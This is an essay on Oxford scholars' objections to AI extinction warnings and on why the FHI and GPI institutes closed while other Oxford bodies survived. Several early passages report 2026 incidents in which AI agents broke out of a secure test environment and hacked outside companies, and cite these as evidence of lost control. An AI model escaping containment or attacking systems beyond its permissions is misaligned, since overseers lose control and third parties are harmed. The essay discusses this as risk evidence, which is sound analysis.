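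Other Oxford academics agreed with her. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), the engineer Lionel Tarassenko doubted that thinking about long-term risks without supporting data could achieve much, because extrapolation is so unreliable. Matthias Holweg of the business school thought that AI was several key stages of development away from getting out of control.

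Even if they were right that the odds are "close to zero", the risk may still be too large to ignore. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of AI doomsday, rests on a basic rule of risk management. The worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 deaths in expectation, without counting future generations. The rule has limits, since anyone can invent a disaster and give it a tiny probability. It justifies investigating a danger for which there is some evidence, but not unlimited spending on it.

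There is also more evidence now. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, lists incidents that AI companies disclosed that summer. OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had worked together over several months to break out of a secure test environment, and had then attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI firm. In September Google announced that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. Such incidents are supporting data of the kind Tarassenko said was missing, though they can't show how likely extinction is. He had named the autonomy of AI systems as a key risk, and wanted researchers independent of the companies to study the dangerous behaviour of driverless taxis.

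Wachter's estimate was explicitly about the technology of 2023. Three years later, companies are reporting that they have temporarily lost control of their agents, which makes a forecast that puts the danger centuries away very hard to defend.

### Is the fear based on a poor theory of intelligence?

In *No need to wait for the future* (2023), Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote that AI was not on a path to machines that surpass human intelligence, "assuming such a thing is even possible". Floridi's argument that modern AI has separated successful action from intelligence supports this claim. A chess program beats every human without knowing what a game is, so its victories don't show that it is getting closer to having a mind. On this view, people who fear superintelligence mistakenly assume that there is a single quantity that machines will keep gaining until they outdo us at everything.

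That is a fair criticism of some versions of the argument. Chalmers's proportionality thesis about self-improving AI, for example, treats intelligence as a single quantity. But the argument that AI will seek power depends only on systems being good at reaching goals. If Floridi is right that machines can act effectively without understanding anything, that is hardly reassuring, because a system that doesn't understand what a person is won't hold back out of sympathy.

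Floridi's dishwasher example suggests a better objection. AI may work well only in surroundings that people have arranged for it, which would greatly limit what a hostile system could do in a forest or on a battlefield. But people have already arranged much of the world for software. Banks, markets, offices and power grids all run on computers, so an agent that could act only through computers could still reach most of what it needed. People can also choose to keep AI out of some of these places, and Floridi's emphasis on human design is useful in making that choice.

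### Does it distract from harm in the present?

Wachter and Mittelstadt's main objection is that talk of extinction is a distraction. In 2023 they complained that focusing on imagined catastrophes "diverts attention from real ethical dangers" and does a disservice to the people and planet that AI is harming now. Recruitment software might favour men for computing jobs because it has learned that most computer experts are men. The programmers' website Stack Overflow had to ban answers from ChatGPT because they looked human but were often wrong. A medium-sized data centre can use 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, and companies don't publish enough data for anyone to know the full environmental impact.

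Many others said the same that summer. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who called talk of extinction a ghost story that people were using to "hijack attention". But nobody had much evidence that worrying about one danger made people worry less about another.

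The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and measured how concerned participants were about different risks.

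Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich statement that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the experiments to argue that different worries about AI tend to reinforce one another.

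The result is strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines distract readers from other harms, but much weaker evidence about politics. Survey respondents can say they are worried about everything, while a parliament has limited time for debate and a research council has a fixed budget. Reading headlines in an experiment is also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but treats the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

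The evidence is mixed on whether extinction warnings draw governments' attention away from other dangers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, trace the influence of these warnings on the European Union. The president of the European Commission repeated the Centre for AI Safety's warning in a speech to the European Parliament, and a year later Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist prominent in AI safety, became chair of a working group on the Commission's code of practice for AI. This shows that the warnings had influence, but not that the EU gave less attention to other dangers. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Mittelstadt expected it to focus mostly on "far-fetched long-term risks". When the government published its reports, he was relieved that they gave near-term risks more attention than he had feared, though he called the neglect of environmental damage a huge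 oversight. By the Paris summit of 2025, policymakers had moved away from existential risk, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*.

Testing the claim properly would require counting parliamentary hearings, research grants and regulators' staff before and after the warnings of 2023, and estimating what would have happened without those warnings. The answer could differ between funders. Effective altruist donors who fund AI safety would probably otherwise have funded pandemic prevention or global health, so research on biased algorithms may have lost little funding. A government with one budget for all AI research has to choose more directly between safety research and research on bias.

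The forum post adds that people disagree about whether existential risk is a distraction partly because they disagree about how probable it is. Someone who thinks AI has a serious chance of killing everyone won't regard work on that risk as a distraction, even if other problems have to wait. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) avoid this difficulty by making a milder complaint in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*, a paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously, but object when superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while very capable models already need urgent regulation.

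Anyone who wants strict rules for AI may also get more support by talking about the present harms that Wachter and Mittelstadt study than by talking about existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

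### Who gains from the warnings?

Wachter called the 2023 statement "a publicity stunt" and said, "It will attract funding." Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that researchers, many of them women, had been warning for years, but politicians took an interest only when powerful men with ties to big technology companies did. She thought tech executives' conflicts of interest were too serious for them to advise governments on regulation.

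Warnings that AI might end the world could benefit AI companies in several ways. They make the product sound extremely powerful, which may impress investors. They can take up time that lawmakers might otherwise spend on copyright or privacy. They can also lead to safety rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru calls the warnings "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get regulation that serves the industry, and wants the companies held liable under existing law. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He thinks AI companies defend themselves differently, by flooding the debate with possible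 future dangers.

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion 17 days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the dangers of AI. This shows that the essay didn't scare investors away, but it isn't good evidence that the essay attracted them, since a deal of that size usually takes longer than 17 days to arrange.

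The main reply is that a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it, just as burglary is real even though companies that sell burglar alarms have a reason to exaggerate it. Bostrom and his colleagues at FHI were writing about these dangers years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the companies can't have invented them. Even some hostile critics think the insiders are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, writes that "this isn't just marketing hype" and that people in the laboratories believe what they say, though he sees no reason why the rest of us should believe them.

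The warnings also don't clearly help the companies sell AI, because they could lead to laws against it. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the laboratories were in "full panic" about public hostility to AI and feared that both American parties would rush to slow it down. A former Anthropic employee, who had worked there for four months, had just drawn 142 million views on X with a warning that AI could end humanity.

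The suspicion is still a good reason to keep companies from writing their own rules and to have outsiders check what they say about their models, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) accepts both points. The digital rights group has campaigned for years against the use of AI in surveillance and war, and its director, Evan Greer, wants strict regulation that holds companies accountable for past harm and prevents future harm.

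### "AI's existential crisis"

Wachter and Mittelstadt returned to the subject after a month of warnings from the AI companies themselves. In mid-September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly, because AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand and control it. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed his call.

On 20 October Mittelstadt and Wachter responded with *AI's existential crisis*, which calls on the public to demand more from these companies than promises of growth. Their reason is that the public "funds and fuels" the technology.

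In 2023 the scholars had asked people to turn their attention away from predictions of catastrophe. Now they treated the companies' predictions as a reason to make demands on the companies. They could do this without changing their minds about the probability of extinction. If the warnings are true, a promise of growth is poor compensation for the danger, and if they are exaggerated, the companies owe the public an explanation for frightening it.

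The argument also continues a complaint Mittelstadt made in 2023, when Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he would not rush to regulate a technology that nobody yet understood. Mittelstadt replied that researchers understood a good deal about AI, and that by waiting, the government was letting companies decide what could be regulated. He wanted it to start from society's values, as Europe had with its 1995 data protection law and its anti-discrimination laws, which applied to new technology whatever it could do. He also warned against giving the companies' business models "a free pass", because they might depend on copyright and privacy violations on an unprecedented scale.

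That approach could also help prevent catastrophe. A law that made developers prove a system safe before releasing it could do so without mentioning extinction. But a duty to avoid discrimination or careless speech wouldn't stop a developer from training a dangerous agent in its own laboratory before any customer used it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke out of a test environment. Regulators who worry about loss of control therefore need powers over training and testing that consumer law doesn't usually give them.

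### Disagreements at the institute and beyond

The OII's critics of existential-risk talk don't all hold the same view. Floridi worked extensively on principles that Mittelstadt considers insufficient by themselves. Floridi also granted that superintelligence is logically possible, whereas Wachter and Mittelstadt left even that open. Wachter's remark about a publicity stunt is harsher than anything Mittelstadt said about the British summit, where his main concern was who would set the rules. Wachter and Mittelstadt don't speak for the department, and most of their colleagues study other subjects, such as work, health and misinformation.

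Some scientists elsewhere in Oxford want more research on the dangers of advanced AI, and their reasons partly answer Wachter, who said in 2023 that she preferred to work on bias and environmental damage because she could measure them. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Osborne, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also shares some of the OII's politics. Asked about the same speech by Sunak, Osborne wanted democracies to govern both the rewards and the risks of AI, because a few opaque technology firms were governing them instead.

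## What do the closures show about housing such work in a university?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed despite publishing in good journals, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed despite receiving a very large grant. The three Oxford bodies that still work on the ethics of AI each began with a large gift, teach students, and had senior Oxford academics ready to take over when a director left. Because all three share these advantages, it is hard to say which matters most. But the closures do show what a founder and a university should agree on before they hire anyone.

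### Seven bodies compared

The table compares FHI and GPI with the three surviving Oxford bodies and two organisations outside the University. "Unconfirmed" means there is no good recent evidence. According to Sandberg, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left Oxford in 2021 to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began in 2012, with FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as its founding executive director.

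| Body | Unit above it | Main funder | Kind of money | Permanent posts | Teaching | Size beside its host | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Faculty of Philosophy | Open Philanthropy, from 2017 | Grants | Very few | None required | Larger than the faculty at its peak | Closed in 2024 |
| GPI | Faculty of Philosophy | Open Philanthropy | Grants | A few | No degree course | 15 full-time researchers in 2022 | Closed in 2025 |
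| Institute for Ethics in AI | Faculty of Philosophy | Stephen Schwarzman | Large gift | Several | College teaching and doctoral students | 16 academics, some shared | Open |
| Uehiro Oxford Institute | Humanities Division | Uehiro Foundation | Endowment | At least one chair | Master's course and some undergraduates | Small part of the division | Open |
| Oxford Internet Institute | Social Sciences Division | Shirley Foundation, at the start | Gift and public money | Several | Master's and doctoral degrees | A department itself | Open |
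| GovAI | None since 2021 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None at a university | No degree course | No host | Open |
| CSER | University of Cambridge | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The comparison depends mainly on the five Oxford bodies, because GovAI has no host that could close it and too little is known about CSER's present position.

### Good papers were not enough

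FHI's closure fits the view that a university protects research it recognises as academic, but GPI's closure doesn't. GPI's closing page lists papers by its staff in *Ethics*, *Noûs*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, which are among the most respected philosophy journals. Before GPI closed, Ough cited it as a comparable institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy.

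GPI's style of work may still have helped its standing with the faculty, which allowed it to recruit while FHI could not. But by 2025 GPI seems to have needed a new director and money for the next year's salaries, and producing good papers doesn't secure either.

### Gifts and grants

The institutes that survived had more secure funding. The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) started with £10 million from the Shirley Foundation and £5 million of public money, according to Times Higher Education's *Internet flagship steams ahead*. The Institute for Ethics in AI was founded with money from a £150 million gift. The Uehiro Oxford Institute has an endowment, and its deputy director writes in its *Annual report 2024-25* (2025) that its work now has support "in perpetuity".

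FHI closed while holding millions that it could not spend, so having plenty of money does not guarantee that an institute will survive. GPI's closure is a better argument for secure funding. An endowment is capital that a university invests so that it can spend the returns indefinitely. If a university spends 4% of an endowment each year, it would have needed about $58 million to replace the $2.3 million a year that GPI received on average from Open Philanthropy. The $17.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave would have produced about $700,000 a year as an endowment, enough to sustain a much smaller institute with a handful of researchers.

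That might have been a poor use of money for a donor who expects advanced AI within a few years and so has good reason to spend now, while research can still influence what happens. The people most worried about AI may therefore be the least willing to fund the kind of institute that survives.

An endowment also doesn't make an institute indifferent to its donor. Ties with Japan, where the Uehiro Foundation is based, are one of the three "pillars" of the Uehiro Institute's work. A large founding gift doesn't end all worries about money either. In the University of Oxford's job advertisement *Institute Manager* (2025), the Institute for Ethics in AI sought someone to find opportunities for growth that would help to "ensure financial stability", in a post that ends in September 2029.

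### Students and successors

All three surviving institutes teach. The Oxford Internet Institute has offered graduate degrees since 2006 (*Our History*). The Uehiro Oxford Institute reports that its master's course had 108 applicants for 28 places in 2025–26, and that its staff also teach undergraduates in philosophy and medicine. The first seven members appointed to the Institute for Ethics in AI included two associate professors who would also be tutors at Hertford and Jesus colleges (Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI*). One of its first two postdoctoral fellows, Carina Prunkl, came from FHI.

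Teaching gives people outside an institute a reason to want it to continue. If the Uehiro Institute closed, somebody would have to look after its current students, and Oxford would lose a popular course. When FHI closed, no degree course depended on it. GPI's summer fellowship and its programme for young economists were valuable to their participants, but the University could do without either.

A permanent post protects the person who holds it more than the institute around it. Greaves is still a professor at Oxford, although GPI has closed. But permanent staff can help an institute survive the loss of a director. Between autumn 2025 and October 2026, all three surviving bodies changed directors, and each successor was already an academic at Oxford. Edward Harcourt, who took over the Institute for Ethics in AI, was a professor of philosophy and had spent four years as a research director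 at a public funding council. By contrast, GPI's second director was on leave from Toronto, and no permanent successor followed her. Two of the survivors' new directors are only interim, so those institutes still need permanent ones.

### Friends and subjects

FHI's bad relations with the faculty did it a lot of damage, but GPI closed without any public sign of a quarrel. Good relations may be necessary for a small institute to survive, but they aren't enough.

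The OII had powerful backers from the beginning. Andrew Graham, who was about to become head of Balliol College, proposed it with a member of parliament, and the vice-chancellor supported the proposal. Part of the Shirley gift went to Balliol, according to Democracies Online Newswire, so the college also had a stake in it. FHI once had a similar backer in the Oxford Martin School, which provided 60% of its money between 2005 and 2016. Open Philanthropy then gave FHI much more money, but an American foundation had less influence inside Oxford than one of the University's own schools.

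Oxford seems to have tolerated research on human extinction, even though both closed institutes studied the far future and the surviving groups mostly study AI that people already use. GPI grew for years under the same faculty, and the Institute for Ethics in AI has a lecturer who works on duties to far-future people. Cambridge also opened a centre with existential risk in its name.

The faculty may have objected more to the effective altruism movement than to the subject. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the University and the faculty had rarely shown much interest or pride in the movement, and blamed "personal grudges". This is one outsider's opinion, but both closed institutes had close ties to effective altruism and those that survived don't, which fits this explanation too.

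### What seven cases cannot prove

The surviving Oxford bodies combine large gifts, teaching, available successors and less controversial subjects. To separate the effects of these factors, we would need cases such as an endowed institute that closed or a grant-funded one with no teaching that lasted for decades. Such cases surely exist, but these seven were chosen for their connection to AI, and none clearly fits either description.

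FHI and GPI closed within 16 months of each other, but they are not independent cases, because they shared a faculty, a main funder and a building. A change in any of these could have hurt both. At FHI's wake, Ord called its closure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to bring it about. If he was right, fixing one problem might not have saved the institute.

The result of the comparison also depends on when it is made. In 2018, when FHI was 13 years old and had just received the largest donation in the faculty's history, anyone comparing Oxford's institutes would have called it a success. The Institute for Ethics in AI has existed for less than half as long as FHI did.

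Survival is also a poor measure of an institute's value, because one that does important work for ten years and then closes may achieve more than one that lasts a century. Sandberg warns that organisations can forget their purpose and use up resources that others could use better, and he takes some comfort in the thought that FHI did not outlive its usefulness.

### What a university gives

A university can pay people to criticise AI companies. When the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) opened, Graham said that its founders prided themselves on their independence "from both government and any major company". Dutton, the OII's founding director, asks in *Personal Reflections on Twenty-Five Years of the Oxford Internet Institute* (2026) whether the department can protect that independence now that its subject provokes such strong feelings.

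Universities can have ties to the AI industry too. The Human-Centered AI Lab at the Institute for Ethics in AI aims to train "philosopher-technologists", according to Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a founding fellow of the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit named in the Oxford Humanities Division's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*. A university lab's connections therefore deserve the same scrutiny as a non-profit's, though this one doesn't show that Anthropic influences the lab's research.

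Peer review, which Forethought does without, can persuade academics who would ignore a report on a think tank's website.

A university also brings in students from many subjects. FHI's doctoral scholarships went to people in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, and the Institute for Ethics in AI has a similar range. Some of those students will later work on AI in government or industry, where they may have more influence than their teachers.

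Governments often listen to Oxford researchers. Several FHI staff gave evidence to the British parliament, and Dafoe spoke to a European Parliament subcommittee on security and defence. In 2025–26 the Uehiro Institute hosted a Cabinet Office official and held a workshop on ethical decisions in national emergencies. It isn't clear how much of this access depends on the University's name, since independent groups also advise governments.

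Finally, some large funders mainly support universities. The European Research Council awarded FHI €2 million for a project on making decisions under extreme uncertainty. The Wellcome Trust has given more than £5.5 million to a project led by Savulescu on deep disagreements about values in medicine. An institute that can win such grants needn't depend on a single philanthropist, although both FHI and GPI eventually did.

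### What it costs

Hiring is slow even when nobody obstructs it. The Institute for Ethics in AI advertised for its manager on 10 September 2025 and planned interviews for 27 October, almost seven weeks later. That doesn't include the time needed to approve the post or the successful candidate's notice period.

Oxford's pay is modest by the standards of the AI industry. University of Oxford's *Career Development Research Fellows X 2* (2025) lists salaries of £39,424 to £47,779 at the Uehiro Institute for researchers with doctorates in fields such as AI ethics. FHI had to use the University's pay scales even when donors would have paid more. Ough writes that some of its administrators could have earned vast salaries in business.

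A faculty that covers one subject is also poorly suited to research that needs several. Besides the difficulty of appointing senior people from other fields, Sandberg complains that Oxford expected candidates to have conventional academic careers, which he says sometimes made it practically impossible for FHI to hire people from under-represented groups. GPI partly solved the problem for its economists. They formally belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but GPI's *Predoctoral Research Fellow Economics* (2020) promised new recruits a desk in the Department of Economics as well. The OII avoided the problem by becoming a department itself, with staff from many disciplines.

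Universities usually charge overheads, a share of each grant that pays for buildings, libraries and administration. No public figure exists for what Oxford charged FHI or GPI. Overheads are reasonable if the institute gets good administration in return, but FHI's founders had reason to doubt that they were getting it, since one small grant took 308 emails.

Small restrictions can wear people down too. FHI lost the ability to update its own website in 2022. At Trajan House, University regulations kept FHI's researchers out of a nap room that staff of the neighbouring charities could use.

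### The case for leaving

A non-profit can avoid most of these problems. It can set its own salaries, hire a software engineer as easily as a philosopher, and publish a paper as soon as it is ready. Sandberg says GovAI has had "great success" since leaving the university. GovAI clearly survived the move, though Sandberg is sympathetic to it, and it might also have done well if it had stayed.

Forethought's weak point is its dependence on a few donors. If the two organisations that advise many of its funders lost interest, Forethought would have no students, endowment or faculty to fall back on, and its researchers would have no permanent posts like the one Greaves kept.

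GPI relied heavily on one foundation, which is the main weakness of many small charities, and it also had to follow Oxford's rules on appointments and pay. GPI and FHI got some operating money through an outside charity, but they still couldn't appoint University staff without the faculty.

### The faculty's side

The faculty had to answer for people it would not have chosen to hire, working on projects it had not planned. For example, the University was responsible for their safety when they travelled, and the faculty had to help investigate Bostrom's old email.

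FHI's short contracts also made far more work than its size suggests. If all 40 of its staff had contracts of two and a half years, about 16 contracts would end every year. If FHI extended 30% of those, it would have to replace about 11 people a year to stay the same size. A group of 40 philosophers who each stayed for 40 years would need to replace one person a year. An office that had always managed long appointments could easily be overwhelmed by short ones.

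A faculty may also worry about its own character. Its members teach and mark exams, which FHI's researchers did not have to do. A donor who can pay for more researchers than the faculty employs can change what the faculty is known for without choosing who is hired. Philosophers could object to this even if they thought FHI's work was excellent.

None of this excuses how the faculty and University treated FHI's staff. A host can reasonably decide that an institute has grown too large, but it should tell the people whose jobs are at risk and give them time to move elsewhere. Hammond learned of the closure from an IT worker. Confidentiality doesn't explain that, though it may explain why Oxford has said little about individuals.

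### A series instead of an institute

Some philosophers of AI are building a community without creating an institute. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, reported the launch of *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, an annual volume with its own conference. Despite the name, nobody on its editorial team is at Oxford. The executive editor, Seth Lazar, is at Johns Hopkins University, and the associate editors are at University College London and the University of Hong Kong.

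Lazar thinks philosophy of AI has often been on the margins of the discipline, partly because its researchers have had to work alone. He wants the conference to bring them together. It will be in Washington, where he expects people to decide much of AI's future. He also argues meeting in person matters more now that an AI system can write a "superficially-plausible" philosophy paper in one attempt. If papers become that easy to write, a long argument with a well-informed critic may test an idea better than another publication would.

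A series like this has no research staff, so no faculty can close it by refusing to renew their contracts. It resembles the network that GPI's second director described, in which most of the work happens at other universities. The editors also encourage contributors to post their drafts online, so people can read a paper long before the volume comes out.

But unlike FHI, a series can't give a young philosopher two years to work on a risk that no department cares about. It depends on universities to employ its contributors, and by Lazar's account the subject has often been marginal there. The call for papers opened only in October 2026 and covers AI and computing in general, so it is too early to say how much of the work will be about catastrophic risk.

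### What to settle in advance

Sandberg quotes an FHI member who doubted that anyone could recreate the institute by copying its structure, because so much depended on rare people and their way of working. A written agreement can't supply those people, but it could prevent some of the disputes that drove them away. Before accepting money, a founder and a host should settle at least these points:

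- How many people can the host look after? If the institute grows beyond that number, the donor should pay for more administrators, and the host should agree to appoint them.
- Who approves new staff, from which disciplines, and within how many weeks?
- What counts as good work? The host may want journal papers while the donor wants advice for governments. They should also decide who will review the institute, and promise to tell its staff the result.
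- How much notice will the funder give before it stops paying? The institute should keep enough in reserve to honour its existing contracts, and could use part of a large grant to endow a teaching post.
- Who speaks for the institute if the director resigns or is suspended? FHI needed a deputy with that authority in 2023.
- Who will keep up relations with the host? Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings with the faculty's head of administration cost very little and solved many of FHI's early problems.

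They should also agree on how the arrangement will end. The host should have to give its reasons in writing and allow staff enough time to move together, as GovAI's staff did. The agreement should settle who keeps the institute's name, website and unspent money, and whether another department may take over the institute. With such terms, FHI might have been able to leave in 2020 with most of its researchers and much of its grant.
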